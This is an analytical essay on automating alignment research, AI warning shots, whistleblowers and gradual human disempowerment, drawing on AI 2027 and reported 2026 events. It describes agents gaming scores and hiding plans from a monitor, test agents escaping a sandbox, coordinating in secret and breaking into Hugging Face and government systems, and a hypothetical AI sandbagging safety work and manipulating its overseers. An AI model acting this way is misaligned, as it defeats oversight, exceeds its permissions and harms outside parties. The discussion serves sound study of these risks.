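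The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so some found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. In the programming task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, when they were supposed to learn from the weak model's labels.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They gave teams of five Claude agents ten common faults to reduce in small models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. The agents had up to 48 hours and could train a model for about half an hour to test each idea. For every fault, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

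The team then asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, allowing each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

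A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In two-thirds of these, agents resubmitted the same method hoping to get a better score by chance, but in a few they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The method that the team reported did not come from any of these attempts.

One part of the study comes close to the inductive step. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that still lacked most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released version, with all of Anthropic's training, scored 72 per cent. As far as the audit could measure, a weaker AI had therefore done most of the work of aligning a stronger one. The audit covered only the ten known faults, so the result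 provides little evidence about faults that nobody has thought to test for.

In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), research agents tried to create new benchmarks, and humans were still pivotal in coming up with the ideas. Chen and colleagues found that starting from a human's idea gave agents no advantage, but the researchers had already supplied the benchmarks. Together, these results suggest that AI is good at improving a score but much less reliable at deciding what to score. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the design of good tests to become the main bottleneck. *Aligning Autoresearch* also reports that current agents aren't good enough at locating cheating within a piece of research, which they would have to do well to check one another.

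### When capability research speeds up as well

The same systems can also do capability research, which would bring superintelligence closer. But even if AI sped up both kinds of research equally, it would shorten the delay needed for alignment to be ready in time. Suppose human researchers would need 20 years to learn how to align a superintelligence and ten years to build one. They would have to hold back for ten years, which is hard to imagine without a treaty. If AI makes both kinds of research 20 times faster, alignment takes one year and superintelligence six months, so a delay of six months is enough, which a single company with a good lead could manage.

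The danger is that alignment research speeds up less than capability research. If alignment research becomes only five times faster while capability research becomes 20 times faster, alignment takes four years and the necessary delay is three and a half years. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggested this could happen because developers can measure capability by revenue and try again after a failure, whereas alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. Capability research might therefore be inherently easier to automate. Chen and colleagues also think alignment may improve more slowly, because feedback on capability is easier to get. An AI deliberately holding back on safety work would produce the same pattern, and a company might find it hard to tell the difference.

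### Whether a few months could be enough

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a few months of alignment research would probably not be enough, even with AI's help. A clever misaligned system can hide its faults until it no longer needs to, so researchers can't just test for them and fix what they find. He also expects the way developers build AI to change several times on the way to superintelligence, and each change could force them to stop, reassess and perhaps restart a training run. He added that most things take more than three months, and that safe methods may take longer than unsafe ones.

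Kokotajlo concedes that a billion aligned AI researchers, each as good as a human and thinking 100 times as fast, could plausibly solve the alignment problem in a few years. Each would do 25 years of thinking in three months. Wen and colleagues go further and say that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours.

But thinking faster doesn't shorten an experiment. Suppose a research programme would take humans ten years, including one year of waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up. If AI did the other nine years of work 100 times faster, that work would take about a month, but the year of waiting would remain. The programme could finish in three months only if waiting took up no more than about 1.5 per cent of the original ten years.

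Some alignment research may meet that standard. Carlsmith notes that experiments on AI run at computer speed and often need much less computing power than capability research. The agents in the August study needed only half an hour to train each model. However, Chen and colleagues warn that the more serious faults may appear only when an AI works for days at a time, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. If a company also had to repeat a large three-month training run, two repeats would use up all the time between the committee's vote and superintelligence in *AI 2027*.

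## Warning shots, leaks and responsible leaders as rescuing events

Even a few months of alignment research requires that nobody race ahead during that time. In a scenario without a treaty, something else has to persuade people to stop. Usually this begins with a warning shot, an alarming but survivable AI incident that could prompt people to act. The incident provides evidence, a leak makes the evidence public, and a few decision-makers act on it. The 2022 scenario in which a trading system crashes the markets needs no leak, because the resulting recession is already public. *AI 2027* includes all three events.

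### The memo, the leak and the vote

OpenBrain never catches Agent-4 doing anything plainly hostile before the vote, so its researchers have only indirect evidence. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as though they had been using part of their intelligence to do the work badly. Tools that read the copies' internal states detect thoughts about deception and takeover that their work gives no reason for. Attempts to provoke bad behaviour also produce a few suspicious results.

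Each sign could be harmless, and the internal-state tools are known for false alarms. Suppose the researchers begin by giving a 10 per cent chance that Agent-4 is working against them, and each of the three signs is three times as likely if it is. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to

(1 ÷ 9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3 to 1,

or 75 per cent. But if a single harmless quirk would explain all three signs, they count as only one, and the chance is 25 per cent. A worried researcher and a relaxed one can therefore look at the same memo and reasonably disagree.

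OpenBrain's executives read the memo with interest but don't stop, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, which also reports that the company's AI could help make biological weapons and could do most white-collar jobs, so people with very different worries get angry at the same time. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and one in five Americans calls AI the country's most important problem.

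Before the leak, OpenBrain's executives could weigh the memo against their lead by themselves. Afterwards they share the decision with government officials, even though the leak gives OpenBrain no new information about Agent-4.

The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that would let work continue at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down in one ending and 6–4 to continue in the other, so two members changing sides would reverse the result.

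Public pressure can make a large difference to a vote this close. If each of the ten members decides independently and has a 40 per cent chance of voting to slow down, the chance that at least six do so is about 17 per cent. If the newspapers and angry voters raise each member's chance to 60 per cent, the chance of a slowdown rises to about 63 per cent.

Agent-4 could also put pressure on the members. One reader of the scenario pointed out that it runs the company's cybersecurity and presumably advises people on both sides of the argument. It could leak embarrassing facts about the cautious members or help the others argue their case. A co-author called this the best objection the team had received. He replied that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at office politics, and that no player had tried this in the team's exercises. He conceded that if Agent-4 did manipulate the vote,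 the result would be something like the race ending.

For the rescue to work, the AI must fail visibly before it can win, insiders must be able to speak, and leaders must be willing to make a sacrifice while a rival is close. Events in 2026 tested all three conditions, though with AI much weaker than Agent-4.

### Whether AI fails visibly in time

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a cybersecurity test with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Most of them ran on a research model OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had meant many of them to work alone, but they found a way to exchange messages, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves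 a "swarm". They were trying to cheat on the test, but cheating gained them nothing because they had misunderstood how OpenAI scored it.

Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated independently. They found that about 1,200 agents had joined the messaging and about 700 had worked together on the attack. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to learn something useful for the others. In about 7 per cent of the records the investigators studied, an agent had disguised what it was doing.

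OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Theo Bearman, a policy researcher quoted by Common Dreams, called it a "quintessential warning shot". One of the independent investigators described it as a major warning shot that might be the last. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating had involved one agent tampering with one test. The investigator thought the July incident was more than halfway from there to an AI takeover, and that another jump of the same size might lead agents to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. The investigator expected agents to be capable of this within about six months.

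Other incidents came to light afterwards. By mid-October, Fortune reported, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that breached government websites during testing. In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to the magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

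These cases show that AI can fail visibly long before it is able to take over, but they don't show that a more capable AI would also fail visibly. The agents in July disguised their actions to fool an automatic grader, and the investigator thought they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people. An AI that hid its faults until it was too late, as Kokotajlo fears, would give no warning.

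The chance of a useful warning also depends on how long AI spends between being able to do noticeable harm and being able to hide it or win. If each month brings a 20 per cent chance of a visible failure, an interval of six months gives a

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74 per cent

chance of at least one. If AI research speeds up so much that the interval lasts only two months, the chance falls to 36 per cent.

Somebody also has to recognise the warning. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was and let the tests resume. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's own alarm went off on the 19th. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only after somebody notified the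 FBI. OpenAI says its current system for reading models' chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The company had such monitors in July but wasn't running them on these tests.

OpenBrain's researchers do rather better than this. They combine several weak signs and write their memo while Agent-4 is still doing useful work and has harmed nobody outside the company.

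### Whether insiders can speak

Hugging Face could report the break-in itself, so the public did not depend on a leak from OpenAI. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has no outside victim who could do this, so the scenario relies on a whistleblower. The scenario also makes leaking harder, because in August 2027, two months before the leak, the White House has OpenBrain take extreme measures against spies, including wiretapping its own employees.

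The scenario gives OpenBrain about ten experienced alignment researchers on the secret project. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of going to the press, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

If fear of punishment reduced each researcher's chance of leaking to 2 per cent, the chance that at least one of them would leak would be about 18 per cent. So few people know enough to leak anything important that a company can make a leak unlikely without frightening everyone into silence.

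American law gives AI whistleblowers little help. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers aren't illegal yet. Building a misaligned AI, for instance, may not break any rule. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported it. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements were stopping them from raising concerns.

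California has since passed an AI safety law promoted as protecting whistleblowers. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is covered.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him any more details. Balesni had been working with other companies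 on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders can't settle who is right, since OpenAI has not published what the researchers allegedly disclosed. Either way, the dismissals could discourage others. Even if the company is sincerely enforcing a confidentiality rule, its employees may conclude that discussing safety with outsiders is dangerous. The three researchers said they feared that this had already begun. The person who leaks OpenBrain's memo would certainly have broken such a rule, so a company could have an ordinary reason to punish the leak that saves everyone in the story.

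Four days before the three researchers made their letter public, Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. One commentator reported in September that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier incident that changed how people understood the one in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at the end of October to protect whistleblowers.

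A leak also requires someone inside the company to have collected the evidence. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among other teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders of this research all reported to its head of safety. But if the work is scattered, it may be harder for anyone to see that several weak signs form a pattern.

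Employees can still warn the public by resigning, without giving away company secrets. An Anthropic researcher resigned publicly in September and warned that AI could threaten human existence, and Lau and colleagues report that the resignation went viral. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a single insider can start a national debate. But OpenBrain's committee needs the results of specific tests on a specific model, and an employee who wanted to publish those would face all the obstacles above.

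### Whether leaders accept the cost

The companies' leaders took more precautions in 2026 than a cynic might have expected. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it was preparing for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It also told staff who receive the most serious alerts to stop the activity that triggered the alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

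*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory. Willison (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that the best argument for speed is the need to build defences against other people's AI. Pachocki added that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and both companies pledged to do so. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models.

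This resembles the committee's choice, since each company had a close rival and accepted some delay. But OpenAI gave up less than OpenBrain, which shuts down its best researcher and loses its whole lead. OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, within weeks of its report on the incident. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company already had an unreleased model more powerful than Astra. It also quotes a New York politician on technology companies' long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A week after OpenAI admitted its part in the incident, Altman had gone to Washington to argue for the speedy release of its latest model.

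OpenAI can also end its pause at any time. The 20 Democrats who wrote to Altman asked him to keep the pause in place until independent oversight exists.

The American government has shown that it can act quickly. The White House first got Anthropic to hold back its Mythos model simply by asking, as described in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The White House had no specific legal power to block a release, and Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October, an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the arrangement a licensing system in practice.

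The withdrawal supports one part of *AI 2027* by showing that officials can stop a leading company without a new law. They also don't need to be convinced that an AI is misaligned, as long as they think it matters to national security. But an order like this one controls who may use a finished model, and Agent-4 is dangerous before OpenBrain sells it to anyone.

Improvised powers are also hard for outsiders to judge. By August the administration was keeping its rules for testing advanced models private. Fortune (2026) quotes a campaign group's complaint that a safety rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

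Donald Trump's position changed during September. He first dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", then on the 29th signed an accord on the safety of advanced models with the heads of the leading companies. Lau and colleagues describe the measures by the White House and the industry as voluntary. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills quickly. These events could support either a scenario in which the president makes the right decision or one in which he makes the wrong one.

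### Whether warning shots change the law

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected American legislation. He called these focusing events because they suddenly draw the attention of politicians and the public to a problem. Change then depends largely on whether an organised group has proposals ready. Scientists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for prevention. No comparable group did this with hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

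The history of drug regulation fits this well. A bill to reform it had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 Americans, many of them children. The deaths helped to get the bill moving, and in June 1938 Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. Congress had also argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

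Something similar happened in July 2026, when the break-in gave politicians an argument for what they already wanted to do. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the incident, members of both parties introduced a bill that would require audits and transparency reports from leading developers. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, notes that they took it from a broader existing bill. On the same day, two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the act's sponsors cited the incident, but that their draft is dated 13 July, before the public knew about the break-in.

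The Kill Switch Act might not have required OpenAI to report the incident that inspired it. Developers would have to report only certain grave incidents, and only if these happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test.

Interest has lasted longer than a single news cycle. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One proposal would ban superintelligence. Florida has tried to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. After the November elections, the technology policy coalition Chamber of Progress asked the new Congress, in which Democrats will have the majority, to set safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for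 new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

It is hard to say how much of this the warning shots caused, because the viral resignation, Amodei's essay and rapid progress in AI all came within a few weeks of each other. By 4 December Congress had not passed any of the three main proposals. Transformer reports that each would let the government block dangerous models, and that one, the SAFE AI Act, would also let it limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

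The opposing argument is that people get used to warnings. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, earlier fears about biological weapons, disinformation and stock market crashes haven't come true, so the public dismisses the people who warn about Agent-5. The safety team keeps writing urgent memos, and the company ignores them, as it ignored earlier ones. Later, Agent-5 makes sure that the committee never sees the kind of evidence that would make it stop.

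Engineers can get used to real faults as well as false alarms. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters had been damaged on earlier flights, but those flights ended safely, and NASA gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Two milder examples could be OpenAI's slow response to what its staff saw in May and the reaction of one reader of the investigator's article, who wondered whether he had misjudged the incident because it hadn't surprised him.

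People can also take a warning seriously but draw a narrow lesson from it. OpenAI found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in the same kind of test when it gave them the instructions and software that its public products use. Another reader asked why the company hadn't disconnected the test computers from the internet. Both points are good reasons to take better precautions during testing, but not to slow down. OpenBrain's committee has to conclude that the model itself is the problem, and a series of accidents with practical fixes might make that harder to believe.

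The public may get used to small incidents while specialists use each one to improve their reform proposals, which then pass after a larger incident. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly AI advances. Congress took about eight months to act on the poisonous medicine and 17 months to act on the *Exxon Valdez* spill, although it had been discussing both subjects for years. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives about two months after the vote in the race ending and about six months after it in the slowdown ending. At either speed, a new law would come too late, and people would have to rely on executives and officials to use their existing powers, as OpenAI and the Commerce Department did in the summer of 2026.

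## Scenarios where AI is aligned but people lose influence

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the executives and officials who stop a dangerous AI in time are left in charge of its safe successor. By 2030, the superintelligence does what its owners want and almost everybody lives comfortably, but most people have very little say in what happens next.

### Life after 2028

Fusion power, household robots and cures for many diseases arrive in 2029. AIs and robots are on course to do almost all the work, and people live on a generous basic income or take makeshift government jobs. Foreign aid helps end poverty even in developing countries. Inequality grows enormously because anyone who owned the right AI shares becomes a billionaire or trillionaire. Even the trillionaires rank below the few people who control the AIs.

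Everyone can use their phone to consult a superintelligent adviser that tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system that mostly limits itself to real crime, and the AI's skill at public relations defuses much of the dissent. Some people want to ask the AI, now called Safer-∞, what humanity should do with its future. Others reply that it could persuade people of its own vision so easily that it would in effect be deciding for them.

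In 2030, large crowds in China demand democracy, and the government's AIs sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup follows, aided by drones and followed by elections. The American and Chinese AIs have been planning this for years, and they privately divided up the resources of space before Chinese citizens gained the vote. Much the same happens elsewhere, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

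### Whether the committee gives up its power

In *AI 2027*, the joint committee that took charge of OpenBrain after the leak still controls the AIs. According to the scenario, this can't last, because people will eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand that it return that power to democratic institutions. The committee must then either comply or use the AIs to subvert democracy, and the scenario treats both as plausible.

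The committee could give up its power if some members want power shared more widely and warn Congress or the press about colleagues who don't. Congress could do little if the AIs all worked for one side, but a divided committee can't use them that way. Control might then pass to Congress, where more people are likely to care about outsiders' interests, and eventually to the public.

Other members may have no moral objection to keeping power. Some may also have broken the law on their way up and fear that a superintelligent investigator would find out if they lost control. Safer-∞ could offer them a plan that is almost certain to work, requires no violence and leaves elections looking normal. Since Safer-4 could foresee all this in 2028, the decisive struggle has probably happened by then. Committee members would know the result by 2030, but the public might not.

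*AI 2027* also describes how a smaller group could seize power. Soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, but an army of robots loyal to one person would not refuse. An executive could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to him and have them pass this loyalty on to their successors. A president could instead openly claim the right to command the AIs, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal.

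The suggested safeguards start with training AIs to follow the law. Testers would try hard to get military AIs to join a coup. In a real constitutional crisis, those AIs would either follow their best reading of the law or stay out of the conflict. Developers would publish the principles that govern an AI's political advice and give broad groups of people access to the same capabilities. Many other people, with help from their own AIs, would watch anyone using an especially powerful capability.

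OpenBrain's committee adopts a few such rules. Changes to the AI's goals need the whole committee's approval, and every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly get its help against the others. These rules protect the members from one another, but they don't protect the public if all the members agree to stay in power. The AI's readable reasoning also makes secret loyalties harder to hide, but that protection ends when OpenBrain moves to Safer-3.

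Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the scenario in 2026, describe the ending without extinction as "an irreversible concentration of power". Scott Alexander, who helped to write it, says on Astral Codex Ten that a timeline like this one either ends the world or leads to "permanent techno-oligarchy". Both descriptions are bleaker than the scenario's own text, which leaves open the possibility that the committee steps down. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said that a president can't do much with nuclear weapons in a domestic political struggle, whereas superintelligence would be extremely effective. (Plan A tries to avoid the problem by spreading equally capable AIs among many companies and countries.)

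### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence as AI takes over economic, political and cultural roles, without a committee or a coup taking control. This could happen even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human work and cooperation to function, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. AI weakens the second reason first, and people then find it harder to steer institutions with their votes and money.

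People can usually buy things because they earn money by doing useful work. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of the American economy and payments for labour at about 60 per cent. If AI does the work, the money goes to whoever owns the AI unless governments redistribute it.

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This encouraged governments to educate people and give them political rights. It also limited what rulers could do, because police and soldiers come from the population and sometimes disobey. Governments funded by oil can ignore their citizens more easily because they don't need their taxes. A government funded by AI companies would be in a similar position, and could have automated police as well. *AI 2027* similarly compares its society of 2029 to a poor country sitting on giant oil fields.

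The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful ideologies can become, but AIs could keep spreading such an ideology without human followers. As an early and mostly harmless example, Kulveit and colleagues point to Sydney, the moody personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote so much about Sydney that their accounts entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies could easily adopt the personality.

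They distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose the economy grows by 30 per cent a year, while the consumers' share starts at 70 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. After ten years their share is

0.7 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 24 per cent,

but the economy is 1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8 times as large, so people consume nearly five times as much as before. Few of them would feel that anything had gone wrong. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some can't afford necessities, even though entertainment may be nearly free.

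Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a related danger in *What failure looks like* (2019). As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, he thought a sudden takeover was unlikely and expected machine learning to make people better at getting "what we can measure", with slowly worsening results. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crimes without making anyone safer. He also warned that training could produce patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, dominate a system and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. Better alignment would help here because Christiano's AIs pursue the wrong targets, but it would help much less against gradual disempowerment, which can happen even if every AI has the right target.

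### Objections to the argument

New technology has usually made people better off, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may not, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to others. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do, whereas AI may learn to work that out too.

People might also notice what was happening and stop it, though anyone who resisted would be at a disadvantage. A company that insisted on human supervision would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that limited AI would fall behind its neighbours. Companies would also spend some of their growing wealth on persuading voters and politicians to let them continue. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that prevention would require international coordination, among other things. If they are right, a world that avoids an AI takeover without exceptional coordination might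 still need it, or something close to it, to keep people in charge afterwards.

A third objection is that institutions keep each other in check. Governments regulate companies, for example, and could tax AI and share out the proceeds. The reply is that companies also influence governments, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape laws and public attitudes. Redistribution also turns the economic problem into a political one, because it makes people depend on the state for their income just when the state no longer depends on them.

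People could instead own shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical argument against relying on this: England's landed aristocracy had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, this decline was relative, and the aristocracy could still afford food.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption, common to several accounts of gradual disempowerment, that AI will improve without interruption. If progress stalled while companies still needed human workers, people would keep much of their bargaining power. The slow-progress scenarios are therefore better for human influence than their modest economic growth suggests, though there is no sign so far that progress is about to stall.

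Pensioners are another reason for doubt, because democracies spend a great deal on them even though they do little paid work. Pensioners can vote, and their example suggests that political rights can protect people long after their labour has stopped mattering. It doesn't show what would happen if nobody worked, because pensioners also have working relatives who expect to grow old themselves.

### A story in which the AIs obey and people still lose control

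In L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025), researchers learn to control AIs' goals in time, and no treaty halts development. By about 2030, office workers mostly attend meetings and approve decisions that AIs have already made. Some governments require a human in the loop, but firms that obey have to compete with fully automated ones, so they look for ways around the rule.

American politicians then try to spread ownership. A law passed in 2033 lets people borrow money to buy robots and sell the robots' services in their own district. Someone in Prescott, Arizona, might own ten plumbing robots and do almost no work himself. But well-connected people soon take control of the licences, and most people still own nothing that earns income.

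Elsewhere, people's safety depends on the character of their rulers. North Korea lets a large part of its population starve. This alarms China's leaders, who promise that there will always be at least a billion Han Chinese, with a decent standard of living and the freedom to have children. American and Chinese security officials worry less about engineered diseases because robots could run the army and the economy even if most people died.

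By 2040 the world's manufacturing output is more than a thousand times what it was in 2025, and governments can barely be persuaded to spend 1 per cent of their resources on people. If people received 1 per cent of that output, they would still have

0.01 × 1,000 = 10 times

everything the world's factories made in 2025. Material comfort for everyone is a few years away, but AIs make effectively all the decisions. The humans who own everything on paper see their wealth rising and have no reason to interfere, and they no longer understand what is going on.

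L Rudolf L thinks that controlling each AI isn't enough to control the future, because some instructions bring more power than others, and after many rounds whatever spreads fastest wins. One reader asked why people would need to understand the world if their AIs were fully helpful. Another argued that looking after human values would cost so little in such a rich economy that competition wouldn't eliminate it.

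The disagreement depends partly on how long competition lasts. Suppose one fleet of robots doubles every year by reinvesting everything, while another devotes 1 per cent of its resources to people and reinvests the rest. The second fleet would be 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 86 per cent as large as the first after 15 years, but only 5 per cent as large after 300. One objection is that expansion will have run out of room long before then. Another is that AIs can copy their values so accurately that selection has no variation to act on. L Rudolf L answered that more intelligence would make competition tighter, but also found a permanent, unchangeable order plausible.

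In the discussion, L Rudolf L attributed the story's better outcomes largely to how the ruling elites see themselves. The American elite thinks of itself as freedom-loving, and the Chinese elite cares about the continuity of its civilisation. The historical parallel is Britain in the 1700s, where early opposition to slavery drew more on Britons' idea of themselves as a uniquely free people than on concern for the slaves. In the story, though, the American elite's sense of duty is already fading by the late 2030s. One reader suggested asking governments now, while it is still easy to ask, for explicit guarantees to people who are no longer economically useful, perhaps in a constitutional amendment. Aligned AIs might then enforce the guarantees more faithfully than a human ruler would.

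### A chief executive who can't understand her company

*What Success Might Look Like* describes how people might stay in control of AIs whose work they can't follow. Alice runs a company that maintains a superintelligence called SuperMind. She can't understand its research, so a copy of it called Bob spends the night working out how to explain the parts that affect people. In the morning he takes her through interactive models. She questions him for several hours, and they settle on the decisions she has to make.

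The idea is that Alice can judge results without understanding the methods, as a shopper can tell that a product doesn't work without knowing how to make it. If a result is too hard for her to judge, Bob has to break the problem down further until she can. People can also change the AIs' goals at any time. AIs from another company check Bob's work, and a human liaison officer called Charlie questions him and gives him feedback.

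The author admits that Charlie could not catch Bob if Bob wanted to deceive him. Charlie's job is to keep the AIs used to seeking human approval, so Alice's control depends on training that has already made Bob honest. It also depends on people making the effort to pay attention. If Alice alone stopped, the AIs would carry on well for a long time, but if everybody did, the system would eventually fail, perhaps quietly, as people gradually became irrelevant.

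The story assumes that researchers have solved the technical problems and that an international institution sets the values for nearly all powerful AIs. The institution doesn't have to halt or slow AI development, but setting it up would probably take about as much agreement as a treaty to do so. Even then, only a few people have jobs like Alice's. Most get their status from a new kind of economy that the author compares to a very advanced version of the game *World of Warcraft*.

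### What the heads of AI companies say about control

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) are much more optimistic. Amodei thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, and he hopes for great advances in mental health and in reducing poverty. Altman expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and thinks people will invent new jobs as they always have.

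Both essays address power. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to stay ahead in AI, and he concedes that the present economic system may eventually stop making sense. Altman wants developers to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands. But they say little about how ordinary people would enforce these aims once companies and governments no longer needed their work. All the benefits could arrive even if people had lost control. Kulveit and colleagues cite Amodei's essay when they imagine an economy that supplies plenty of pleasant drugs but fails to provide some necessities.

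Companies and governments could share these aims and still give up control one task at a time. An official might let one AI draft a regulation and another check it, then later stop reading either version because both are usually right. No single step would look like handing over the government. A rule requiring humans to stay in charge might not prevent this, since it can leave them approving decisions they don't understand, as happens to the office workers in L Rudolf L's story.

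### Two views of whether this is success

Anyone who mainly wants to avoid extinction or an AI takeover can reasonably call these endings successes. Karnofsky's estimate of the chance that people get lucky covers only avoiding takeover, and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* would count as a success by that standard. People in that ending are healthier, safer and richer than people today, most of whom have little influence over their governments anyway. A poor family that gained an income and a cure for a child's disease might not care much who controlled the AIs.

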